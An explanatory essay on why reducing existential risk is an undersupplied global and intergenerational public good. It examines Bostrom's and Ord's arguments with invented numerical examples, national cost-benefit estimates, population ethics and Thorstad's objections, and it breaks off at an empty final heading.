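# Existential risk reduction as an undersupplied global public good across generations

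## Public goods and the argument of Bostrom and Ord

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, along with less likely natural events such as asteroid impacts. Protection against these risks benefits people in every country, and people who will live long after whoever paid for it has died. The philosophers Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, and Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, therefore argue that markets will provide too little of this protection, and so will nations acting separately. They argue that even a united world would probably provide too little, because most of the people who stand to gain do not exist yet.

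The argument has since appeared in policy writing. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, uses the part about nations to explain why governments tend to underinvest. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh expressed both parts algebraically in a lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

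### What the term covers

Bostrom introduced the notion of existential risk in 2002. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The second part of the definition covers futures in which people survive, and Ord describes two. In one, civilisation collapses, and the survivors live without farming on a planet too damaged for them to rebuild. In the other, a totalitarian state rules the whole world and uses surveillance and indoctrination to make itself permanent. Later generations could not reverse either outcome, just as they could not reverse extinction.

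The definition excludes any disaster from which humanity recovers, however many people it kills. Ord also doesn't apply the term to threats to a single country or culture. This restriction helps the economic argument, because if only threats to humanity as a whole count, then all of humanity benefits from protection more or less by definition.

### Clean air and the best amount of it

Economists define a public good by two properties. It is non-excludable: the provider cannot keep anyone from enjoying it, whether or not they paid. And it is non-rival: one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. A good needs both. A film in a half-empty cinema is non-rival, but the owner can charge at the door. Fish in the open sea are hard to fence off, but a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others. (The word "public" does not mean that a government provides the good, only that it has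 these properties.)

Ord uses clean air as his example. When the air in a region improves, everyone who lives there breathes it, and my breathing it takes nothing from you. Markets undersupply clean air because a firm that cleaned it would have no way to bill the people who benefited.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A town of 100 households is next to a factory, and each filter on the factory's chimney costs £1,000. The first filter is worth £50 to every household, the second £40, the third £30, the fourth £20, the fifth £10, and a sixth nothing. To the whole town, the five filters are worth £5,000, £4,000, £3,000, £2,000 and £1,000. The town should have five, since the fifth just pays for itself. But no household will buy even the first on its own, because it would spend £1,000 for a benefit of £50.

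Now suppose a landlord owns 40 of the houses and can collect the tenants' gains as higher rent. The first filter is worth £2,000 to the landlord, the second £1,600, the third £1,200 and the fourth £800. So the landlord buys three and stops, although a fourth would bring the town £2,000 of benefit for £1,000. The other 60 households get three filters' worth of clean air for nothing. They are free riding, which means enjoying a good that others pay for without contributing to it. Their gain is also an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. (So is the factory's smoke, in the other direction.)

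In general, write G for the amount of the good, bᵢ′(G) for what one more unit is worth to person i, and c′(G) for what one more unit costs. The best amount satisfies

b₁′(G) + b₂′(G) + … + bₙ′(G) = c′(G),

so that everyone's marginal benefits, added together, equal the marginal cost. A lone buyer stops much earlier, at the point where

bᵢ′(G) = c′(G).

The gap between the two depends on the captured share, the fraction of a good's total benefit that goes to whoever pays for it. A buyer whose captured share is s will fund another unit only if its total benefit is at least 1/s times its cost. The landlord's share is 0.4, so the landlord will buy a filter only if its benefit to the town is at least 2.5 times its price. For a buyer with a share of 0.01, the benefit would have to be at least 100 times the price.

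In *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), Paul Samuelson derived the condition for the best amount of a public good. He also saw that a market would not reach this amount, because people who expect to pay according to how much they value the good have reason to understate that value. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) made free riding a general theory of groups. Olson argued that large groups do worse than small ones at providing shared goods, since each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. He added that a member with an unusually large stake may end up paying for everybody.

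The usual remedy is for a government to tax all 100 households and buy the five filters. This works because nearly everyone who benefits lives in the government's territory. Bostrom and Ord both ask, in effect, what happens when the benefits extend well beyond any one government's territory.

### Bostrom's paragraph

Bostrom makes the public-goods argument in a single paragraph of his paper. He spends most of the paper arguing that existential risk matters enormously, and in the final part he asks why so few people work on it despite its importance. His answers include lack of understanding and lack of motivation, and the public-goods argument is part of his discussion of motivation.

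Bostrom begins by classifying existential risk mitigation as a global public good, which he defines as non-excludable and non-rivalrous. Those two properties define any public good, and a global one also has beneficiaries in all or most countries. He writes that economic theory suggests markets tend to undersupply such goods, because each producer of safety, even a large nation, can capture only a small portion of the value. For this step he cites a 1980 economics text by Feldman and 1999 work by Kaul on global public goods. The reasoning is not specific to existential risk and would apply equally well to a stable climate.

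Bostrom adds that this case is worse than that of many other global public goods. He calls existential risk reduction a "strongly transgenerational" good, then corrects himself to "pan-generational". In the paper's classification of risks, a trans-generational risk affects humanity for numerous generations, while a pan-generational one affects all, or almost all, future generations. Hence "even a world state may capture only a small fraction of the benefits", the part that goes to people already alive.

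The paragraph doesn't state how small this fraction is, but its figure of "quadrillions" of future people could come from an estimate earlier in the paper. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length, or ten quadrillion. The eight billion or so people alive today would be fewer than one in a million of them. This comparison only counts people, and it assumes that the long future will arrive if we avoid catastrophe. It also leaves out settlement beyond Earth, which would make the share much smaller.

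Bostrom ends by saying that future people would willingly pay the present generation astronomical sums for a slight increase in its efforts to protect them. Both sides would benefit, but "obvious transaction difficulties" prevent the trade, because people who do not exist yet cannot pay anyone. Future people are therefore not free riders in the way the 60 households are, since the households could contribute and choose not to.

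Bostrom treats the public goods problem as one of several reasons for neglect. The paper later lists free-rider problems among the barriers to mitigation, along with cognitive biases, institutional incompetence, moral lethargy and several others. Bostrom also words the argument cautiously, writing that markets "tend to" undersupply these goods and that a world state "may" capture only a little of the benefit.

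### Ord's three levels

*The Precipice* takes up the same idea at the end of its second chapter, after a long moral case for protecting humanity's future. Ord claims that the world neglects existential risk, then looks for the causes of this systematic neglect in economics, political science, psychology and the history of the subject. He starts with the economic explanation, which he develops by widening the group that makes the decision.

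Ord observes that the market supplies many things very well but a few kinds of things, such as clean air, badly. He notes that local and national governments usually solve such problems by funding or regulating the good themselves. Like clean air, protection from existential risk benefits all of us, and protecting one person does not come at another's expense, so we should expect the market to neglect it.

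At the second level, Ord considers national governments. A country that acts alone bears the full cost but receives only its own share of the global benefit, which Ord puts at about a hundredth for Britain. Even a well-informed government that serves its citizens' long-term interests undervalues protection, because most of the value goes to citizens of other countries. Each country would therefore like to free-ride on the others' efforts. Leigh's examples of what governments may hope others will pay for include safer laboratories and stronger controls on the release of advanced AI models.

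Ord adds a point missing from Bostrom's paragraph, that the forces that produce too little protection also produce too much risk. A government considering a dangerous policy weighs only the harm to its own people, so it ignores nearly all of the downside. Leigh's model includes both problems. The probability of extinction rises with a stock of dangerous capability and falls with a stock of defensive capacity, and mitigation can work by slowing the growth of the first or building up the second. Either way, the marginal benefit of mitigation to society exceeds the marginal benefit to whoever undertakes it.

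Ord concludes that the world would manage existential risk best at the global level, and observes that it has no effective institution for the job. His third level is the generation. Protection benefits people not yet born as well as people around the world today, which makes it an intergenerational public good. Even a fully united world might therefore undervalue it and largely neglect it.

The two versions agree on substance. Bostrom discusses the market and the nation together in one sentence, while Ord separates them, which I think makes the logic easier to see. At each level the obvious remedy is a larger decision-maker, but at the last level there isn't one.

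### The argument as premises

Set out in steps, the shared argument runs as follows.

1. Protection from existential risk is non-excludable and non-rival.
2. Whoever pays for protection weighs mainly their own benefit.
3. Each nation's captured share of the benefit is small.
4. Each generation's captured share of the benefit is small.
5. So protection is undersupplied: the world provides less of it than would be best once the benefits to everyone are counted.

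Protection from extinction is non-excludable and non-rival almost by definition. Nobody can survive the extinction of humanity, so nobody can buy a private exemption from it. The claim is less clear for existential risks that don't involve extinction. The rulers of a permanent world tyranny might like it, in which case preventing it would not benefit them. The claim also applies only to the reduction in risk, not to everything that reduces it. A place in a bunker is excludable and rival, even if the survival of the species that the bunker secures is neither.

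The argument depends heavily on the premise that payers weigh mainly their own share of the benefit, which is a rough empirical claim about motives. A government or donor that gave strangers' interests full weight would fund the best amount however little of the benefit it received itself. Ord allows for something like this later in the chapter, where he points to the movements for the environment, for animals and against slavery, in which citizens pressed their leaders to act for the sake of others.

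The claim that each nation gets only a small share of the benefit is also empirical, and population figures are almost enough for a rough estimate. The claim that each generation's share is small is partly a forecast that humanity could have a very long and populous future if it avoids catastrophe. It is also partly moral, because it counts people who will exist only if we succeed among the beneficiaries. Bostrom assumes near the start of his paper that the value of a life does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. Leigh likewise makes the intergenerational externality conditional on giving moral weight to future people's wellbeing. Someone who gives it no weight can still accept the whole argument about nations. On that person's view, though, a world state would capture nearly all of the benefit of preventing extinction, so there would be little reason to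 expect it to spend too little.

The conclusion also assumes, though neither author spells this out, that some protective measures are worth their cost to everyone together but not to the payer alone. If filters cost £100 instead of £1,000, the landlord would buy all five, since even the fifth is worth £400 in rent, and capturing only 40% of the benefit would cause no undersupply. A small share of a vast benefit can still be a lot of money. Small shares create a presumption of undersupply, but the size of any shortfall depends on what protection costs and how fast its returns diminish.

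Calling a good "undersupplied" also compares its supply with an ideal, and that ideal depends on a moral standard, since somebody has to decide whose benefits count and how to measure them. Samuelson's approach measures them by what people would give up to have the good, which in practice gives the rich more weight. The comparison also doesn't show how much is actually spent. A world could devote a tenth of its income to protection and still fall short of the best amount, or spend very little and reach it, if little could usefully be done. Ord's remark that humanity spends more on ice cream than on making sure its technologies do not destroy it is separate evidence, which could not have come from the five steps. Those steps don't establish who should pay, either. In the town, the best amount is five filters at a total of £5,000, whether the households split the bill, the landlord pays it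 or the factory does.

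## Why nations acting separately would spend too little

Ord estimates that Britain receives a hundredth of the benefit of reducing existential risk, because its population of about 70 million is just under 1% of the world's. He puts the share at 1/50 for Russia, 1/20 for the United States and 1/5 for China. An American government that counted only the benefit to its own citizens would therefore fund a measure only if the worldwide benefit was at least 20 times the cost. For a British government, the benefit would have to be at least 100 times the cost.

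The same fractions apply to harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some dangerous research would bring Britain $5 billion and impose an expected loss of $200 billion on the world. Britain's share of the loss is $2 billion, so its government allows the research, and the world is $195 billion worse off in expectation. Ord adds that this oversupply of risk gets worse once individuals and small groups can create existential risks, because they bear an even smaller share of the harm.

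### An invented example

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that spending x billion dollars on protection is worth 400·ln(1+x) billion to the world. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as x grows, so the early spending does the most good. One more billion is worth 400/(1+x) billion, and the world should keep spending until this falls to 1 billion, at x = 399. A country with captured share s gets s times as much from each extra billion, so it stops at x = 400s − 1.

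| Who decides | Captured share | Spending it would choose alone ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world | 1 | 399 |
| China | 1/5 | 79 |
| United States | 1/20 | 19 |
| Russia | 1/50 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 1/100 | 3 |

China pays 79 billion and the United States, Russia and Britain pay nothing, so the world doesn't get the sum of the national amounts. Once China has paid, another billion would be worth 5 billion to the world but only a quarter of a billion to the United States, which is less than the billion it would spend. If the United States did pay 19 billion, China would cut its payment to 60 billion and the total would stay the same.

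So the world spends about a fifth of the best amount. The loss in benefit is proportionally smaller than the shortfall in spending, because the first 79 billion produces most of the benefit. After subtracting the cost, the world gains about 1,674 billion, compared with 1,998 billion at the best amount. This result depends on the formula I chose, and the loss would be larger if returns fell off more slowly.

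A deal to share the 399 billion cost among all countries in proportion to their benefits could make every country better off. China would pay about 80 billion, hardly more than it pays alone, and its benefit would rise from about 351 billion to 479 billion. The United States would pay 20 billion for an extra 32 billion of benefit. But Britain could drop out, save its 4 billion and lose only about 40 million in benefit. Every small country would be tempted to do the same, so the deal needs some way to keep its members in.

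The argument so far assumes that countries can buy a little more or a little less protection. Suppose instead that a single project costs 10 billion, is worth 1,000 billion to the world and is useless half-built. The American share of the benefit is 50 billion, so the United States would gain even if it paid for the whole project alone. China and Russia would too, and Britain would break even. Each country's share of the benefit is the same as before, but the main danger now is that each waits for another to pay.

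### Total effort, best effort and the weakest link

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it may instead equal the largest single contribution or the smallest. Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, list the way contributions combine as one of four properties that affect how well the world supplies a global public good, along with non-rivalry, non-excludability and how far the benefits spread.

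Asteroid defence depends on the best single effort, because one successful deflection would save everyone. In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary for Resources, the economist Scott Barrett supposes that astronomers discover a huge asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. He is confident that a single country would pay to deflect it without international cooperation. But the collision in his example is certain. A country deciding whether to guard against a one-in-a-million chance would have to multiply its benefit by that chance, and might decide the project wasn't worth it.

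Asteroid deflection can be supplied even when there is a great deal of free riding. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be greatest for best-effort goods like this one and least for weakest-link goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. But only the largest effort counts toward a best-effort good, so a second effort is wasted and everyone except one contributor may as well free ride.

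Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because the virus could spread again from any country that failed to contain it. When the campaign began, smallpox was killing over a million people a year, nearly all in poor countries. Rich countries also gained from eradication, because they could stop giving a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine. In Barrett's account, each country had reason to do its part as long as all the others did theirs.

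When success depends on every country doing its part, it matters less that each gets only a small share of the benefit, because each pays only for its own part. With 100 identical countries, each gets a hundredth of the benefit but also pays a hundredth of the cost. The problem is more often a country that can't do its part. The last case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, when Somalia still had a government able to help. That government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate the disease today. The natural remedy is for richer countries to pay for the work in countries that can't do it themselves. In slides for UN DESA (2023), the United Nations' economic and social department, Todd Sandler likewise links income transfers between countries, leadership and coalition-building to the way countries' contributions combine.

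Arms races are harder to stop than the weakest-link problems they resemble, in which one country that refuses to hold back can undo the restraint of all the others. No country stood to gain from keeping smallpox in circulation, whereas a country that builds a weapon its rivals have given up may gain an advantage over them. Competing AI developers have a similar incentive. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* covers mutual restraint and weakest links in separate chapters. Ord's remark that the world has no effective institution for managing existential risk matters most here. Without one, he writes, the world reacts more slowly, and a single objecting country is more likely to derail the whole effort.

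Mitigating climate change depends on total effort, as in the example with 399 billion. Barrett calls it the hardest global public good to supply. When he wrote, soon after the 2007 climate conference in Bali, Canada's emissions were more than 30% above its Kyoto Protocol limit, and the treaty gave Canada no incentive to comply.

Protection from existential risk includes goods of all three kinds. Research on a vaccine that works against many viruses is close to a best-effort good, since one success can serve everybody. Laboratory safety is closer to a weakest-link good, and monitoring for new pathogens depends partly on how many places take part. Ord's fractions therefore don't translate directly into a prediction about spending. They give the most reason to expect a shortfall where total effort counts, and the least where one large state can buy the whole solution.

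### What the United States would buy for itself

Whether a large state's share is too small to justify serious spending is partly a matter of arithmetic. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley do the calculation for the United States using cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's cost with the money value of its benefits. They consider global catastrophes, defined as events that kill at least 5 billion people. This category is wider than existential risk because humanity might recover from some of these events.

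Their package includes vaccine research, better protective equipment, pathogen monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. The listed costs total $319.6 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.

1. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, each American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
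2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. American agencies put a money value on such savings with the value of a statistical life, the sum people would together pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. At $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Shulman and Thornley treat the whole benefit as arriving after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

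The package passes a cost-benefit test that counts only benefits to Americans, and it would pass even if the government counted only Americans already alive, who would receive about $517 billion of the benefit. With inputs the pair consider more reasonable (a 0.5-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit to Americans is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

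The size of the cut in risk is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours, weighted by the evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This mostly restates the estimate rather than supporting it. But the package would break even with less than the full cut of 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious inputs, a cut of about 0.06 points would be enough, roughly a thirtieth of the 1.85% risk per decade that they derive from Ord's estimates. With the higher value of life and the lower discount rate, 0.025 points would be enough.

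In an online discussion of the paper with Thornley, Ord doubted that these numbers would secure the funding, especially outside America. He pointed out that Britain has a fifth as many people and that its government values a life at about £2 million, which he took to be roughly a fifth of the American figure. The benefits to Britain are therefore about 25 times smaller. That would reduce a benefit-cost ratio of 20 to 0.8, so Britain would not fund the whole package alone even on the generous inputs.

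Ord's second objection concerned the difference between average and marginal benefit. A package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if some of its parts would fail. In the invented example, if the United States had to buy all 79 billion of protection or none, the purchase would pass because it would bring the country about 88 billion of benefit. If it could choose the amount, it would stop at 19 billion. Ord expected a package based on American interests alone to be notably smaller than the one Shulman and Thornley proposed. He also noted that cost-benefit analysts tend to disapprove of large decisions that rest on speculative estimates.

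Thornley agreed that a more detailed analysis should be done at the margin, but replied that nearly every input had been chosen to make the package look worse. The calculation rounded up the cost, put the benefit as late as possible, and left out smaller catastrophes that the same measures would prevent. He thought each part would plausibly pass with more reasonable inputs. In response to the concern about speculation, he said that an unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

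For smaller countries, Thornley suggested coalitions that share the cost. The paper gives the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious inputs, this is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of nations could share the cost and all benefit overall. Ord replied that such agreements are very hard to reach even when they serve both sides, and that a case that depends on them is weaker. Thornley then cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, American cost-benefit analysis favoured acting even if no other country did, and the ratio improved if others joined. The precedent is therefore a good one for measures that the United States would find worthwhile alone, but it gives less support to the trillion-dollar measure, which no country would begin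 alone.

After this exchange, Ord's argument about nations still holds up for Britain and most other countries. For the United States, however, the calculation suggests that the government spends too little even if only its own citizens' interests count. Shulman and Thornley put American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019, and much of that was poorly suited to the most extreme threats.

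### Jones's estimate, and whose money it is

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches an even larger figure for AI alone. He begins with the $10 million or so at which American agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much to spend then depends on how well the spending works. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, and the best division satisfies

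s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the fraction of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With deliberately low values of η = 0.01, δ = 1% and v = 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the person should spend nearly 2% of income.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other uncertain quantities. With no weight on future generations, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of all runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

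These results are of little use for understanding free riding among nations, because the model has no separate nations. Everyone in it spends the same amount, and the risk depends on the total. In effect, a single planner chooses for the whole population, using American values for life and consumption. Jones doesn't specify whether the GDP in question is America's or the world's, which affects whether a country acting alone would spend anything. He notes that if spending were five times less effective than in his central case, the best amount would be zero. If the central case describes world income, a country with a fifth of that income, deciding alone, would find its spending five times less effective and would spend nothing. If it describes American income, the United States should spend heavily even without help from other countries. In either case, people alive today have ample selfish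 reason to pay if somebody can organise the payment.

### Why a state neglects its own interest

U.S. pandemic policy suggests that free riding among nations doesn't fully explain the shortfall, because a government that ignored benefits to foreigners but fully counted those to its own citizens would have spent more. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year to Americans, more than the pandemic measures in their package cost. This calculation excludes benefits to other countries and doesn't rely on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Yet Congress's PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 included only about $2 billion of new money for prevention, and legislators dropped another $2.7 billion when the Build Back Better bill became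 the Inflation Reduction Act.

Elections and news cycles are part of the explanation. Ord observes that they absorb the attention of politicians and officials, who are rarely punished for putting off a problem that won't hurt them while they are in office. An active group of voters can change this, but such groups are strongest when a policy's benefits go to a small part of society, whose members then have good reason to campaign. Protection from catastrophe benefits everyone a little, so no particular group campaigns for it.

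The same public-goods problem arises within a country. Shulman and Thornley write that a safer world is in many people's interest, but "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest", because a campaigner bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh adds that a voter gains almost nothing from studying existential risk, because one vote has so little influence over it. A national government could in principle solve the problem with taxes, as it does for clean air, but some of its voters or leaders would first have to push for this.

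Successful prevention is also hard to see. Leigh notes that when a government tightens control over dangerous pathogens and succeeds, nothing happens, so it can't easily show voters the epidemic they were spared. Responses to a crisis are visible, and people will pay a great deal for them. Jones estimates that Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit deaths once COVID-19 had arrived.

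Ord adds two psychological explanations. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall examples. This works fairly well for floods and house fires, but nobody can recall an existential catastrophe or could learn from one afterwards. People are also insensitive to scale. They tend to think of nuclear war as a single kind of disaster, whether it involves a few weapons and kills millions or involves thousands of weapons and threatens humanity's future. Among senior politicians and officials, Ord found real concern about these risks, combined with a feeling that addressing them was beyond their level of responsibility.

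We can't tell from the pandemic evidence how much each of these causes matters, and some officials may simply have doubted that the money would achieve much. But a treaty that ended free riding among nations would leave the domestic causes in place. Even without those causes, a British government devoted to its citizens' interests would still ignore about 99% of the benefit.

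## Why a whole generation would spend too little

A world government could end free riding among nations by taxing everybody. Suppose one existed that served all 8 billion living people equally well but gave no weight to anyone born later. On Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, its citizens would be fewer than one in a million of the people who gain from protection. If everyone gained equally, this government would fund a measure only when the benefit to all generations was at least 1.25 million times the cost.

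A whole generation might still spend a great deal. In the invented example above, a government for everyone alive would spend the full $399 billion, and in Jones's model, living people have selfish reasons to spend heavily on AI risk alone. The claim that a generation would spend too little is about the further protection that would be worth buying, and the example can't show how much that is. If counting future people made protection 1.25 million times as valuable, the formula would put the best amount at about $500 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output. At that scale, the best amount depends mostly on how much one generation can fairly be asked to give up.

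### What blocks the trade

When a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, they can pay the owner to stop, sue for damages or vote for a government that will tax the smoke. Leigh points out in the Australian Treasury lecture that future people can do none of this. They can't buy insurance either. Their interests affect policy only through the values of people alive today.

Democracies usually help people who have no say by giving them the vote. In *Representing Future Generations*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) points out that this can't work for people who aren't citizens yet. He distinguishes their problem from ordinary short-sightedness. A government can persuade a 30-year-old to pay for pensions because she will be old one day, but it can't appeal to her self-interest on behalf of people living in 2300. He also thinks the usual case for democracy adds to the bias toward the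 present, because if the people affected by a law are its best judges, representatives should listen closely to the citizens they already have.

Unlike climate damage, extinction also leaves no descendants who could condemn the generation that allowed it or undo some of the harm.

### Whether people who never exist can be beneficiaries

For most future people, the effect of protection would be that they exist at all. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a benefit.

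Leigh uses a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more total wellbeing, so every extra happy life is a gain and extinction destroys the value of all 10¹⁶ lives. On person-affecting views, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody in particular. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills, but it doesn't harm those who are never born, because there is nobody to harm. One problem with the total view is that it implies a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Leigh still finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value at all.

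Catastrophes that leave survivors raise a further puzzle, which Parfit called the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on which people have children together and when, and any large event changes both. Suppose civilisation collapses for good. A child born two centuries later would not have existed if civilisation had survived, because her ancestors would never have met. If her life is worth living, the collapse hasn't made her worse off. On a strict person-affecting view, the collapse therefore has no victims among later generations either.

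Ord suggests that even people who see no value in creating future lives will want to prevent such a collapse. Aird (2021), in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, thinks Ord overstates this. Many people hold that it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones, and they may not mind a collapse much if life afterwards would still be worth living. But they would mind a permanent tyranny whose subjects would be better off never having been born. They too should count future people when valuing the prevention of such catastrophes, and the living generation again captures only a very small share of that benefit.

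Extinction may also be bad for reasons that don't involve future beneficiaries. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who regards the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty, and he mentions a possible duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. These reasons change the economic argument, though. If extinction is bad because it ends projects that living people care about, those people get much of the benefit of preventing it. If it is bad because it breaks a duty to ancestors, a generation that risks it acts wrongly, but not by ignoring a benefit to others.

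So the figure of less than one in a million requires the total view or something close to it.

### Paying with debt or with less capital

Future people can pay for risk reduction if the living leave them less. The philosopher John Broome proposed this for climate policy, and the political theorist Matthew Rendall has also argued that governments should borrow more to address climate change.

Suppose a government borrows $100 billion for protection instead of raising taxes. The workers and materials must still be diverted from other present uses. If savers buy the government's bonds instead of financing factories and houses, people consume as much as before, and the next generation inherits greater safety but $100 billion less of ordinary capital. That lost capital is the real burden on later people, since the debt itself only moves money between taxpayers and bondholders. If the borrowing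 reduces consumption instead, the present generation bears the burden.

If the living fund climate mitigation by leaving less capital behind, both they and later generations can gain, because later generations would be better off with a cooler planet and slightly less capital. With extinction, it's less clear that both gain. Suppose a $400 billion programme, funded the same way, cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. In 999 cases out of 1,000, it doesn't affect whether humanity survives, and later people inherit less. In the remaining case, they owe it their existence. On the total view, that one case is worth far more than the lost capital. On a strict person-affecting view, the people who would have existed anyway lose a little and no future person gains, so the living would only be shifting the programme's cost onto later generations.

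Debt also gives a selfish generation no new reason to buy protection, since it could borrow the same $400 billion and spend it on itself. Thompson describes a similar difficulty in the work of John Rawls, who asked what savings rule people would choose if they did not know which generation they belonged to. Brian Barry objected that self-interested people would have no reason to save anything, or even to avoid depleting what they had, unless they cared about the next generation.

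Actual generations leave a large inheritance, some of it deliberately. Debt could help when people care a little about their descendants but don't want to become poorer for their sake. It makes the sacrifice smaller, so a weaker concern for the future would be enough to motivate spending on risk reduction.

### How long the future would last

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives depends on no later catastrophe cutting the future short. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that a generation that survives its own dangers still leaves humanity facing those of the next century. How much its effort achieves depends on what later generations do.

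Let v be the value of one century of human life, and r the chance of extinction in each century. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of all later ones is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, not far above Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, the whole future is worth only four centuries in expectation. At 0.1%, it is worth 999. The table converts centuries to lives at 10 billion per century and compares the totals with the 8 billion people alive now.

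| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected later lives | Captured share of the living |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 billion | about 1/6 |
| 1% | 990 billion | about 1/125 |
| 0.1% | 9,990 billion | about 1/1,250 |

With Bostrom's smaller population of a billion, a 20% risk leaves only 4 billion expected lives, fewer than are alive today. A world government that served only the living would then be in much the same position as China in the argument about nations. It would still ignore most of the benefit, but it would capture far more than a millionth of it.

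Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% saves humanity in two cases out of 100. If the risk then returns to 20%, humanity gains an average of five centuries in each of those cases, counting this one, so the expected gain is a tenth of a century. The gain can be much larger only if later generations cooperate by keeping risk low. Thorstad calculates that if one generation runs a one-in-ten risk, at least 100,000 others would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Such cooperation may be hard to secure because later generations might have to make large sacrifices, people are impatient and only partly altruistic, and no generation can monitor or punish the ones after it.

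Bostrom and Ord argue that each generation spends too little on reducing existential risk because most of the benefit goes to later generations. But if every generation spends too little, the risk stays high and the future is probably short. The living then receive a larger share of the benefit, so the reason for spending too little is weaker.

Their best reply is that the danger may pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought a civilisation that survives its first encounter with powerful technology could learn to control it, and Ord has a similar hope. Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* shows that the value of reducing risk now would depend heavily on how soon the danger passes. With risk at 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and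 0.4 if it lasts twenty.

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner used a model of economic growth to argue that richer societies will spend more on safety, because further consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose. *High risk, low reward* objects that the largest risks come from new technology rather than from consumption. The forecast also assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, but if safety is a public good, they will spend too little. A world government would help only so far, since its stake would be only 20 times that of a country with 5% of the world's people. Settlements on other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at one in ten thousand this century.

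But even a modest chance that risk will fall makes the share the living generation captures small again. Suppose there is a 10% chance that risk falls to 0.1% from the next century on, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The expected number of later lives is then about 1,035 billion, and the living generation's share is under 1%, close to Britain's share in the argument about nations. In Thorstad's model, the share stays near a sixth only for someone who is almost certain that the risk will never fall.

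Falling birth rates could also reduce the number of future people. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. People alive today would then make up between a fifth and three-tenths of all beneficiaries. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) uses standard population models to challenge Parfit's claim that losing everyone would be far worse than losing 99% of humanity. But such projections require birth rates to stay low for centuries, and a modest chance of recovery would again add a great many expected lives.

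### What a 5% discount rate does

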